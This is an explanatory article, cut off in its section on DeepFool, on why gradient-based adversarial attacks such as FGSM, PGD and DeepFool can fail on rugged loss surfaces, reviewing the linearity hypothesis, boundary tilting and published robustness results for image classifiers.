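# Why gradient-based adversarial attacks can fail on rugged loss surfaces

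## What does a gradient-based attack assume about a model?

A gradient-based adversarial attack looks for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier answer wrongly. The attacker calculates how the model's error would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input, then uses the result to choose which direction to move the whole input. If the classifier gets the changed input wrong and the change is within a stated limit, the changed input is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled a panda before the change and, with high confidence, a gibbon afterwards.

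A gradient-based attack assumes that the gradient, which describes how a model's loss changes very close to one input, is still accurate farther away. If the loss rises and falls sharply over short distances, that assumption is wrong, and the attack can fail on a model that is easy to fool. Researchers use these attacks both to break models and to measure how hard they are to break, so a failed attack can make a model seem more robust than it is. Most of the foundational work on this problem dates from 2014 to 2020 and concerns image classifiers.

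### Classifiers, losses and budgets

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image written as a list of n numbers, and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities, and the classifier predicts the most probable class. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. It is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

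Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and treats the loss L as a function of the input, called the loss surface. Its gradient ∇L, the input gradient, lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value rose. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes all n entries in one pass. Attackers raise the loss because doing so usually moves the input toward the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. The answer changes only when the input crosses that boundary, so a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer.

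A norm measures the size of the change δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make in the chosen norm. A common choice for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Each photograph has 3,072 such values, so changing all of them by the full budget gives an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is fairly large even though the change at each pixel is tiny.

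*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes attackers by what they know. White-box attackers have the model's weights and can therefore compute its gradients, while black-box attackers can only submit inputs and see predictions. A black-box attacker can still compute a perturbation on another model and try it on the target, a method called transfer that often works.

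Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. It is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the best possible attack, and the bound can be loose. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, tested one CIFAR-10 network that scored 85.11% on unmodified images. With perturbations limited to 8/255, it scored 56.76% under an attack they rated weak, 53.96% under a strong one and 48.79% under a very strong one.

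The main defence is adversarial training, in which the trainer makes adversarial examples against the model as it learns and trains on those. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

min over weights θ of the average, over the data, of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where y is the correct label. The inner maximisation is the attacker's job and the outer minimisation is the trainer's. Since nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, trainers put the output of some attack in its place, and any weakness of that attack then enters the training.

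### From the first-order expansion to FGSM

An attacker who cannot maximise the real loss can maximise a simpler stand-in. The first-order expansion replaces the loss surface with its tangent at x:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ

Write g for the gradient. The attacker now wants to make g·δ = g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ as large as possible. Under an ℓ∞ budget each δᵢ can range from −ε to ε regardless of the others, so each term has its own best value, ε|gᵢ|, which it reaches when δᵢ has full size and the same sign as gᵢ. Putting the terms together gives

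δ = ε·sign(∇L), with a predicted gain of ε‖∇L‖₁,

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It is a single-step attack: one gradient, one step of full size.

With three pixels, a gradient of (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, FGSM takes the step (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), for a predicted loss increase of 0.45. A step along the gradient, scaled to the same limit, is (0.1, −0.033, 0.017). Its predicted increase is only about 0.34, because it changes two of the pixels by much less than ε allows. Under an ℓ2 limit, a step along the gradient gives the largest predicted increase. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026), a method for training networks that select a few stable input features, relies on this ℓ2 step, with a predicted increase of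 ρ‖∇L‖₂ for a limit ρ.

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the best step of any size ε. The model computes a single score w·x + b, and the loss depends on the input only through that score and changes monotonically with it. The step that shifts the score fastest is therefore the best step at any distance, and it shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The logistic loss is curved, so the predicted gain in loss is somewhat off even here, but the attacker only needs the right direction. An accurate prediction of the gain is a good reason to trust the direction, but the direction can be right even when the prediction is inaccurate.

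There is no such proof for deep networks. Even so, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images made at the same ε from a standard set of handwritten digits.

### How far to trust the expansion

Suppose that the gradient changes at a rate of at most β, meaning that for any two inputs the gradients differ in ℓ2 length by no more than β times the distance between the inputs. Bubeck's monograph *Convex Optimization* (2014) calls such a function β-smooth and proves that

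|L(x + δ) − L(x) − ∇L(x)·δ| ≤ β‖δ‖₂²/2.

To prove this, we add up the slope along the straight line from x to x + δ, which gives the true change in loss. The expansion uses the starting slope for the whole line. A fraction t of the way along, the gradient has changed by at most βt‖δ‖₂, so the error in the slope there is at most βt‖δ‖₂². Averaging t from 0 to 1 gives the factor of one half.

The predicted gain grows in proportion to the size of the step, while the bound on the error grows with its square. Any smooth surface is therefore nearly linear over a small enough step, but an attack's budget may not be small enough. For an FGSM step that moves every value by ε, ‖δ‖₂² equals nε², so on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the error can be as large as 1.51β. In a hypothetical case where the gradient's absolute entries sum to 100, the predicted gain is 3.14. That prediction is reliable if β = 0.1, because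 the error is at most 0.15, but it is useless if β = 10, because the error could reach 15.

This is a worst-case bound, so a large β removes the guarantee but doesn't mean the attack will fail. Many networks have no finite β because their hidden units use the ReLU function, which has a kink at zero where the gradient jumps. Qin and colleagues therefore trained their own networks with softplus, a rounded version of ReLU.

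They also measured the error directly by searching within the budget for the perturbation where the expansion was least accurate. On CIFAR-10, the largest error they found was around 10 for networks adversarially trained with one or two gradient steps per example, and around 0.1 for networks trained with four or more. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3, so an error of 10 is very large. The search was itself gradient-based and may have missed worse points, so the true maximum errors could be higher. This matters more for the 0.1 figure, because it is the one that suggests the expansion is accurate.

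A loss surface is rugged when its gradient changes direction over distances much shorter than the attack's budget, which can happen even if the surface has no kinks. Suppose the loss is L(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) and the budget is 0.03. The overall trend has a slope of 1, but the ripple has a slope of up to 10 in either direction, so the gradient points left, towards lower x, at about 47% of points. An attacker who follows the gradient from one of these points and takes a full step left always lowers the loss, because the trend subtracts 0.03 and the ripple can add at most 0.02. A full step right would always have raised it. The gradient at these points is correct, but it gives the wrong direction for a step of 0.03.

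### Taking many steps

The natural remedy is to take smaller steps and look again after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with a method they called the basic iterative method, which later authors call I-FGSM:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Clipping moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value. "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" sets the step size α to one level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. A budget of 8 levels therefore gets 10 steps, two more than are needed to reach the edge of the permitted range.

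Mądry and colleagues used the same update but called it projected gradient descent (PGD), its name in optimisation. The attacker takes a step, projects the result back to the closest point inside the budget, and repeats. Under an ℓ∞ budget, projecting is the same as clipping. Usage varies between papers, but PGD usually differs from I-FGSM by starting from a random point within the budget, as *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) describes it. The attacker can then run it again from other starting points and keep the result that is worst for the model.

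The error bound shows why many small steps should work better than one large one. If an attacker splits the FGSM step into k steps of size ε/k and recomputes the gradient before each one, each step has a squared length of nε²/k². The worst-case errors of all k steps then add up to βnε²/(2k), which is the single-step bound divided by k.

Optimisation theory also guarantees progress when the loss is β-smooth. If the attacker moves by 1/β times the gradient, the predicted gain is ‖∇L‖₂²/β and the error is at most half of that, so the loss rises by at least half the predicted gain. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) states this result for any differentiable β-smooth function, whatever its overall shape, though for descent instead of ascent. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) concludes from the same inequality that the step should be shorter when the gradient changes faster.

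Attackers seldom follow that rule because they do not know β. Kurakin and colleagues chose their step count by rule of thumb, and a sign step stays the same length however steep or flat the surface is. Steady progress uphill also does not guarantee that the attacker reaches the highest point within the budget. In the toy example, an attacker taking steps short enough to be safe would get stuck at the top of the nearest ripple.

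The expectation held on ordinary networks. Kurakin and colleagues attacked the image classifier Inception v3 on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. FGSM halved its accuracy even at the smallest budgets, and I-FGSM fooled it more often than FGSM at budgets below 48 levels. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that first-order methods, which use only gradients, can reliably solve the attacker's problem, but allowed that there might be isolated higher peaks that such methods would not find.

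### Three properties that share the name "linearity"

Writers on adversarial examples often say that a network is "locally linear", and they can mean quite different things by it.

Local linearity can mean that the output changes linearly along some direction, so equal steps in that direction change the score by equal amounts. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) shows how to find exactly where a straight line through the input space passes from one piece to the next. In its tests, an image and its FGSM counterpart lay on different pieces, with more non-linearity between them than along a random direction. Local linearity can also mean that the decision boundary is flat near the input. The DeepFool attack relies on this idea when it steps towards a flat estimate of the boundary. A third meaning is that the loss gradient changes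 slowly, as it does when the smoothness constant β is small. Qin and colleagues measured the practical effect of this property.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. Consider a two-class model with the score f(x) = (w·x)³ + w·x, where w has length 1 and the sign of f decides the class. Writing s for w·x, the score is s(s² + 1), which is zero only at s = 0, so the boundary is flat. The output is far from linear, because its slope along w is 3s² + 1, which is 1 at the boundary and 13 at s = 2. At s = 2, where the score is 10, the first-order expansion estimates the distance to the boundary as 10/13 ≈ 0.77, but the true distance is 2. The slope also changes faster and faster as s grows, so no single β covers the whole space. FGSM still picks the best direction everywhere, because the gradient is always a multiple of w.

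The score ‖x‖₂² − 1 is the reverse case. Its boundary is a sphere, but its gradient changes at a constant, modest rate. For a step of 0.01 straight outwards from the boundary, the expansion predicts a change of 0.02, which is wrong by 0.0001. A score can also be exactly linear along one direction and rugged along another, as x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂) is. Showing that a score is linear in one sense therefore does little to show whether it is linear in the other two. For FGSM to work, the signs of the gradient entries that matter most must still point uphill at the far end of the step, which is a narrower condition than any of the three.

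### What a failed attack leaves open

Anyone can check a successful attack by running the classifier on the changed input, but a failed attack can't be checked this way. Tramèr and colleagues describe two possible explanations when FGSM produces only a low loss. The highest loss within the budget may also be low, in which case no adversarial example exists and the model is robust at that input. Or FGSM may have missed a much higher loss because the linear approximation fits the model badly and the search went in the wrong direction.

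Both cases produce the same robust accuracy, and running more attack steps does not reliably distinguish them. Eustratiadis and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier defended by k-Winner-Takes-All, which replaces ReLU with a discontinuous function and makes the loss surface rough. Ten steps of PGD left the classifier with 58.0% robust accuracy. When they averaged the gradient over random points near the current image at each step, robust accuracy fell to 33.1%. Ordinary PGD had therefore missed adversarial examples within the perturbation budget for at least 24.9% of the test images.

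## Are neural networks easy to fool because they behave almost linearly?

The first-order expansion takes little computation, which is reason enough for an attacker to try it. The linearity hypothesis is the stronger claim that adversarial examples exist because networks respond almost linearly to their high-dimensional inputs. If this is right, the near-linearity that makes a network vulnerable also makes its gradients reliable, and attackers can expect gradients to work on nearly any network. The hypothesis began as a reply to an earlier guess that adversarial examples arise because networks are highly nonlinear.

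Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer, and found one for every image they tried. They were puzzled that networks that do well on new images could fail on altered images that look the same as the originals. They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability. Random sampling would almost never land in a pocket, but nearly every image would have one close by, much as every real number has a rational number close by.

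*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes a classifier that decides whether a number is positive, answering correctly for irrational numbers and wrongly for rational ones. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so a random test would almost surely find no errors, yet there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. A network with a boundary like this would be extremely rugged, and a gradient would not help find its mistakes.

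The measurements of Szegedy and colleagues already did not fit this explanation well. Using handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, they measured the root-mean-square change per pixel needed to make a model misclassify its whole training set. The change was 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers each, and 0.062 for a linear classifier with no hidden layer. A linear classifier has no pockets, because it assigns each class a single region with flat sides, yet it was about as easy to fool as the networks.

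### The dimension argument

Goodfellow and colleagues made the linear case the explanation. As with logistic regression, an FGSM step moves any linear score w·x by ε‖w‖₁. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, that is

ε‖w‖₁ = εmn.

The limit ε on the change to each input does not depend on the number of inputs, n, but the resulting change in the score is proportional to n. With enough inputs, changes too small to notice add up to a large change in the score.

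A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has absolute value 0.01 and ε is 1/255, one level on the usual scale of 256. The chosen perturbation then moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the log-odds of the correct class, that is enough to lower its probability from 95% to 5%. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, so they typically move the score by only ε‖w‖₂, which is about 0.015, or 388 times less. The ratio is √n, so the gap between a chosen perturbation and random noise widens as the input gets larger. This would explain why, when Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to digits that people could hardly read them, the network still classified about half of them correctly.

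Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers deliberately build them from nearly linear parts because that makes them easier to train. ReLU units are linear on either side of zero, and maxout units output the largest of several linear functions. Even sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, operate mostly in their nearly straight middle section if the network is well tuned. They concluded that networks are too linear to resist a perturbation designed for a linear model.

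"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" claims both that linear behaviour in high dimension is "sufficient" to cause adversarial examples and that it is their "primary cause" in neural networks. These claims are easy to confuse, but the first is about linear models and the second is about trained networks. The second could be false even if every linear model were vulnerable, because trained networks might be vulnerable for some other reason.

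### The evidence from FGSM and RBF networks

The main evidence was that FGSM worked. Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results:

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) classifier | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
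| Shallow RBF network | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

This is weaker evidence about the deep networks than it looks, because FGSM's direction can be right even when its prediction is inaccurate. The allowed perturbation was also large. A change of 0.25 at every pixel is about four times the distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed for their own small networks, so even a fairly poor approximation can move an image across the decision boundary.

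The RBF result is more interesting because it comes from changing the kind of model. A radial basis function (RBF) unit responds strongly near one point in the input space and weakly everywhere else, so it is far from linear. The RBF network made fewer mistakes than the others, and its average confidence fell from 60.6% on clean images to 1.2% on the adversarial images it got wrong. We should expect this if linearity is the cause, but RBF networks also differ from ordinary ones in many other ways. They generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deeper models with enough of this non-linearity to resist attack, the models could not fit their training data. FGSM also relies on the linear expansion, which should fit the RBF network worst of all the models in the table. The 55.4% error rate is therefore only a lower bound on how often a better attack would succeed.

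Goodfellow and colleagues also compared the models' wrong answers. They made adversarial images against the maxout network and tested the linear classifier and the RBF network on them. When the maxout network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they predicted the same class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would give 11%, so the maxout network does seem to have learned something close to what the linear classifier learned. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the RBF network's agreement, which is also well above chance, to a linear component in its behaviour, though a 4 that looks a bit like a 9 would produce some agreement between any two models.

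Later evidence went against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers and added random noise to them, with 100 noisy copies at each noise level. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial distortion to get completely out of the region where the classifier gave wrong answers. Adversarial examples therefore fill regions of some size, which helps gradient-based attacks. This result is only modest support for linearity, because a smooth curved function also has such regions.

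Tabacof and Valle compared models on the same digits and got a result that is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Logistic regression, which is linear up to its final step, seemed no more susceptible than a deep convolutional network. In the table above, the linear model does worse than the maxout network, with 99.9% errors to 89.4%, but that comparison used FGSM, which is best suited to attacking linear models. Tabacof and Valle used an optimiser to search for a small distortion against each model. This makes their comparison fairer, although it covers only one linear and one deep model.

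### Is high dimension enough?

Tanay and Griffin disputed the dimension argument itself. They agreed that the change in the score grows with n, but argued that the score does too. If both grow at the same rate, adding inputs makes the model no easier to fool.

They tested this by enlarging the handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between the classes, on each version. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits required a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra inputs made almost no difference to how much each pixel had to change.

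Enlarging an image is a special case, though, because each old pixel becomes a patch of about 51 similar pixels with similar weights, so the score grows along with the perturbation. Whether this happens in general depends on how the weights relate to the image. In the example with 150,528 inputs, suppose that the image is a uniform grey, with every value at 0.5, and that the decision boundary is at a score of zero. If every weight is +0.01, the score is 753, and a change in the score of 5.9 is less than 1% of it. If the weights have random signs, most of the contributions cancel and the score is typically about 1.9. The same change is then three times the score, and the attack succeeds easily. In the random case, the score grows with √n while the perturbation's effect grows with n, so the dimension argument holds.

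Tanay and Griffin also built a problem that a linear model solves without having adversarial examples. The images are 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near zero for the left half and nearly equal weights for the right half. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the model's decision boundary, and a person would also say that the resulting image is halfway between the classes. The model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity in high dimension is not enough to make a model vulnerable. This result is consistent with a more careful statement in the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs.

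### Networks with random weights

Tanay and Griffin's objection does not apply when the weights are independent of the input. For a linear function with a random weight vector, the distance from an input x to the boundary is typically around ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. Several theorems extend this result to networks with random weights.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, studied fully connected ReLU networks with independent, normally distributed weights, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Each network has a single output, whose sign is the answer. They proved that for any fixed non-zero input x, following the gradient along a path of length about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips this sign with probability approaching one as the input dimension d grows.

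The proof has three parts. Scale the input so that its length is √d.

1. The output is then small, at most about √(log d) in absolute value.
2. Within a distance of that order around the input, the length of the gradient never falls below a fixed positive constant. Few of the clearly active hidden units can switch off over such a short distance, and because each layer is so much narrower than the last, the units that remain active are enough to keep the gradient from vanishing.
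3. Following the gradient for a distance proportional to √(log d) therefore changes the output by more than its own size, and the sign flips.

The gradient can change direction along the path, because the attacker continually recomputes it. This guarantee applies to an attack with many small steps, and it would hold even for a network quite far from linear, as long as the gradient never became too small.

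Daniely and Schacham also ran a small experiment on trained networks. They scaled images of handwritten digits to length 28, trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to separate odd digits from even ones, and searched for adversarial examples by gradient descent. For most of the 1,000 digits, they found one within a distance of a few units. The result fits the theory, but the theorem does not cover these networks because their weights were trained rather than random and their hidden layers all had 100 units instead of getting narrower with depth.

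A year later, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved a single-step version in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, without requiring that the layers shrink. They credit an earlier paper by Bubeck and others with the two-layer case. For a network of fixed depth with wide enough layers, they proved that one step along the gradient line flips the sign of the output with high probability, and that the length of the step relative to the input is at most a constant times 1/√d. The constant grows exponentially with depth.

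This theorem rests on near-linearity. Bartlett and colleagues showed that over the distance needed to reach the boundary, the gradient changes by much less than its own length. A random ReLU network can have many kinks and still be almost linear, because when a layer is wide, each unit contributes only a little to the gradient, and the few units that switch on or off along the way barely change it.

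It is less clear how far this applies to real networks. The theorem needs the narrowest layer to be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest, and in the proof that power is 240 for each hidden layer, a condition no real network comes close to meeting. People who prove such theorems seldom try to make the constants small, so this one is best read as describing the limit of very wide layers. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that if the depth grows as a polynomial in the number of inputs, a random network computes something close to a constant, and a constant function has no adversarial examples. They left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

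Theorists are still working on whether near-linearity explains why neural networks are easy to fool. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies the usual network design for images. It cites a 2025 paper by Daniely on random convolutional networks whose title gives isoperimetric inequalities as the method. These inequalities limit how much of a space can lie far from the boundary between two large regions, so they can show that adversarial examples exist without showing that the network is nearly linear.

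### How linear are trained networks?

Random weights are a convenient model of a network before training. Training aligns the weights with the images, so Tanay and Griffin's objection applies again. We have to measure whether trained networks behave linearly.

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear pieces of a network that a straight line between two images crosses. A ReLU unit switches from one linear rule to another when its input crosses zero. Along the line, the inputs to the first layer of units change at a constant rate, so one can solve exactly for the points where those units switch. Between consecutive switching points, the next layer's inputs also change at a constant rate, so one can repeat the calculation layer by layer.

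Sotoudeh and Thakur reasoned that, under the linearity hypothesis, an image and its FGSM counterpart should lie on the same linear piece, but they found the two on different pieces. With ordinary training on one of their two datasets, the line towards the FGSM image crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. The middle half of these ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so for about a quarter of the images, the line towards the FGSM image crossed pieces no more often than a random one. They concluded that the hypothesis's fundamental assumption was false.

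However, the number of linear pieces in a function does not measure how far it departs from a straight line. A function on the interval from 0 to 1 with 1,000 equal pieces, whose slopes alternate between 0.99 and 1.01, never strays more than about 0.00001 from a line of slope 1. But a function with only two pieces, which rises from 0 with slope 1 to the midpoint and then falls with slope −1, ends at 0, while a line with its starting slope would reach 1. The random networks of Bartlett and colleagues resemble the function with 1,000 pieces.

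Another experiment by Sotoudeh and Thakur suggests that many of the pieces in trained networks also matter little. On three CIFAR-10 networks, they averaged the gradient along the line from a black image to each test photograph. Computing the average exactly required about 2,600 to 14,000 pieces, depending on the network. Excluding images that needed more than 1,000 samples, about 90 to 220 evenly spaced samples were enough to come within 5% of the exact average.

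They recognised the difficulty and made a second measurement for the adversarial direction. They compared the gradient at the original image, which FGSM uses, with the gradient on every piece along the way to the adversarial image, giving longer pieces more weight. The average error was over 250%, whereas it would have been near zero if the pieces had roughly the same slope.

This is much better evidence that the expansion is inaccurate, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that trained networks are nearly linear over the length of an FGSM step. But it doesn't show how often FGSM's direction is wrong. If the gradient grew to three and a half times its starting length without changing direction, the error relative to the starting gradient would be 250%, but FGSM would still step in the right direction. Sotoudeh and Thakur's lines all ended at images that the network misclassified, so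 FGSM succeeded on every one of them. A network can therefore be strongly non-linear along the path of a successful single-step attack.

Robust networks are the harder problem for the claim that linearity makes networks vulnerable. If the claim is right, a network trained to resist attack should be less linear than an ordinary one, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found the opposite. Networks trained with PGD, or with DiffAI, which trains on guaranteed bounds for the network's output, crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input. Sotoudeh and Thakur could not say whether having fewer pieces makes a network more robust, whether robustness leads to fewer pieces, or whether something else produces both. The earlier caution about counting pieces applies here, but Qin and colleagues measured the error of the linear expansion directly and found it far smaller in networks trained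 against stronger attacks.

The dimension argument resolves this puzzle because the gain it predicts, ε‖∇L‖₁, depends on how steep the loss is. A nearly flat function is also nearly linear, but a small step barely changes its value. Robust training can therefore make a network both more linear and less vulnerable, as long as it also makes the slope small. This means that much of the vulnerability Goodfellow and colleagues attribute to networks being "too linear" comes from steepness. Testing linearity on its own would require changing how quickly the gradient turns while keeping its size and the network's accuracy fixed. The comparison with RBF networks did not keep these fixed.

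### Tilted boundaries and useful features

Tanay and Griffin proposed a different explanation, called boundary tilting. Images occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, and in some directions they hardly vary. A classifier's boundary can be tilted in one of those directions without changing how it classifies real images. The tilt may bring the boundary very close to the images.

Two linear classifiers can both be perfectly accurate even if one is ten times easier to fool than the other. Suppose that inputs have two coordinates. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always within 0.001 of zero. A classifier with score x₁ is right every time, and its boundary is 1 away from a typical input. A classifier with score x₁ + 10x₂ is also right every time, because the second coordinate can change its score by at most 0.01. But its boundary is only 1/√101,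 or about 0.1, away from a typical input, and an attacker reaches it mostly by changing the second coordinate.

Tanay and Griffin measured a linear classifier's tilt as its angle from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer average image. They found that training produces a large tilt when the model overfits. In a version of the black-and-white problem, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. An SVM that was allowed some training errors tilted by about 3 degrees. One that had to classify every training image correctly tilted by about 87 degrees, and its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like noise, much as they do for large image networks. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation, the penalty for fitting the training data too closely, raised the tilt from about 4 degrees to about 83, with the lowest test error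 somewhere in between.

The effect can be extreme. When the images were rescaled before training so that every direction had equal variance, the SVM had a test error of 1.5%, but a perturbation of size around 10⁻¹⁸ could change its answer. The perturbation can be this small because rescaling puts enormous weight on directions in which the original images barely vary, and no argument about dimension would explain a size like that.

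All of these experiments used linear models. Tanay and Griffin only hypothesized that deep networks are vulnerable because of a non-linear kind of tilting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) adds the conjecture that adversarial training works by removing the tilt in directions of low variance. The main difficulty is the claim that overfitting causes the tilt. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set and made adversarial examples against one of them. When the changes were enlarged to a root-mean-square size of 0.1, these examples fooled the other network 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. If each network were fitting accidents of its own training data, it is not obvious why they would share so many mistakes.

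The non-robust-features account can explain that. It holds that images contain patterns that help to predict the class but that small perturbations can erase or reverse. Any network trained for accuracy will learn these patterns, whichever half of the data it sees, and an attacker only has to alter them. Tanay and Griffin's classification includes a similar case, in which some tilting makes a linear classifier more accurate but also gives it adversarial examples. On this view, the data explain which directions are dangerous, and whether the network responds linearly along them is a separate question.

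Linearity could still be part of the explanation, since FGSM exploits a steep and fairly steady response along a fragile pattern. But by 2020 nobody had settled how much each factor contributes. That year, Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt surveyed the field in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* and found no explanation of adversarial images that researchers fully accepted.

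## How does DeepFool use a locally linear decision boundary?

Linear approximations can be useful to an attacker whether or not linearity is what makes networks easy to fool. FGSM applies a first-order expansion to the loss. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies the same expansion to the classifier's scores to estimate the distance to the decision boundary.

They were also trying to find something different. FGSM looks for a high loss within a fixed budget ε, while DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

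Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂, over all r for which x + r gets a different label from x.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "FixedBudget" attacks, which have a set budget, from "MinNorm" attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation. A MinNorm attack produces a distance for each image, and those distances give the robust accuracy at every budget. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and whose distance is greater than ε.

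Any perturbation that changes the label is at least as long as Δ(x), the true distance to the boundary. If two attacks fool the model on the same image, the shorter perturbation is therefore the better estimate of that distance.

### The flat case

Suppose there are two classes, and the sign of a score f(x) = w·x + b decides between them. The decision boundary is the flat surface where f is zero. A perturbation r reaches it when w·r = −f(x). Since w·r can never be larger in size than ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, r must have a length of at least |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. A perturbation along w has exactly that length:

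r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂².

For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and ‖w‖₂² is 25. The smallest perturbation is −(20/25)·(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4. It moves the input to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero.

Doubling w and b would double the score to 40 but leave the boundary where it is, and the formula would still give a distance of 4. A high score alone doesn't mean an input is far from the boundary, because the distance also depends on how steeply the score falls.

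### Curved boundaries and Newton's method

For a general differentiable score, DeepFool uses the gradient at the current point in place of w:

rᵢ = −f(xᵢ)·∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂², xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ.

DeepFool then calculates the score and gradient at the new point and repeats the step until the sign of f changes. It returns the sum of all the steps as the perturbation.

If f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, the decision boundary is a circle of radius 1. At the starting point (2, 0), the score is 3 and the gradient is (4, 0), so DeepFool takes a first step of length 3/4 to (1.25, 0). The next two steps end at (1.025, 0) and about (1.0003, 0). The nearest boundary point is (1, 0), so the remaining distance shrinks from 1 to 0.25, 0.025 and about 0.0003. A single linear estimate would have put the boundary 0.75 away, a quarter less than the true distance.

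The method converges this quickly because each step cancels the linear part of the score, leaving only the error of the first-order expansion. For a β-smooth score, this error is at most β‖rᵢ‖₂²/2. On the circle, β is 2 and the error equals this bound, so after a first step of length 0.75 the score is 0.75² = 0.5625.

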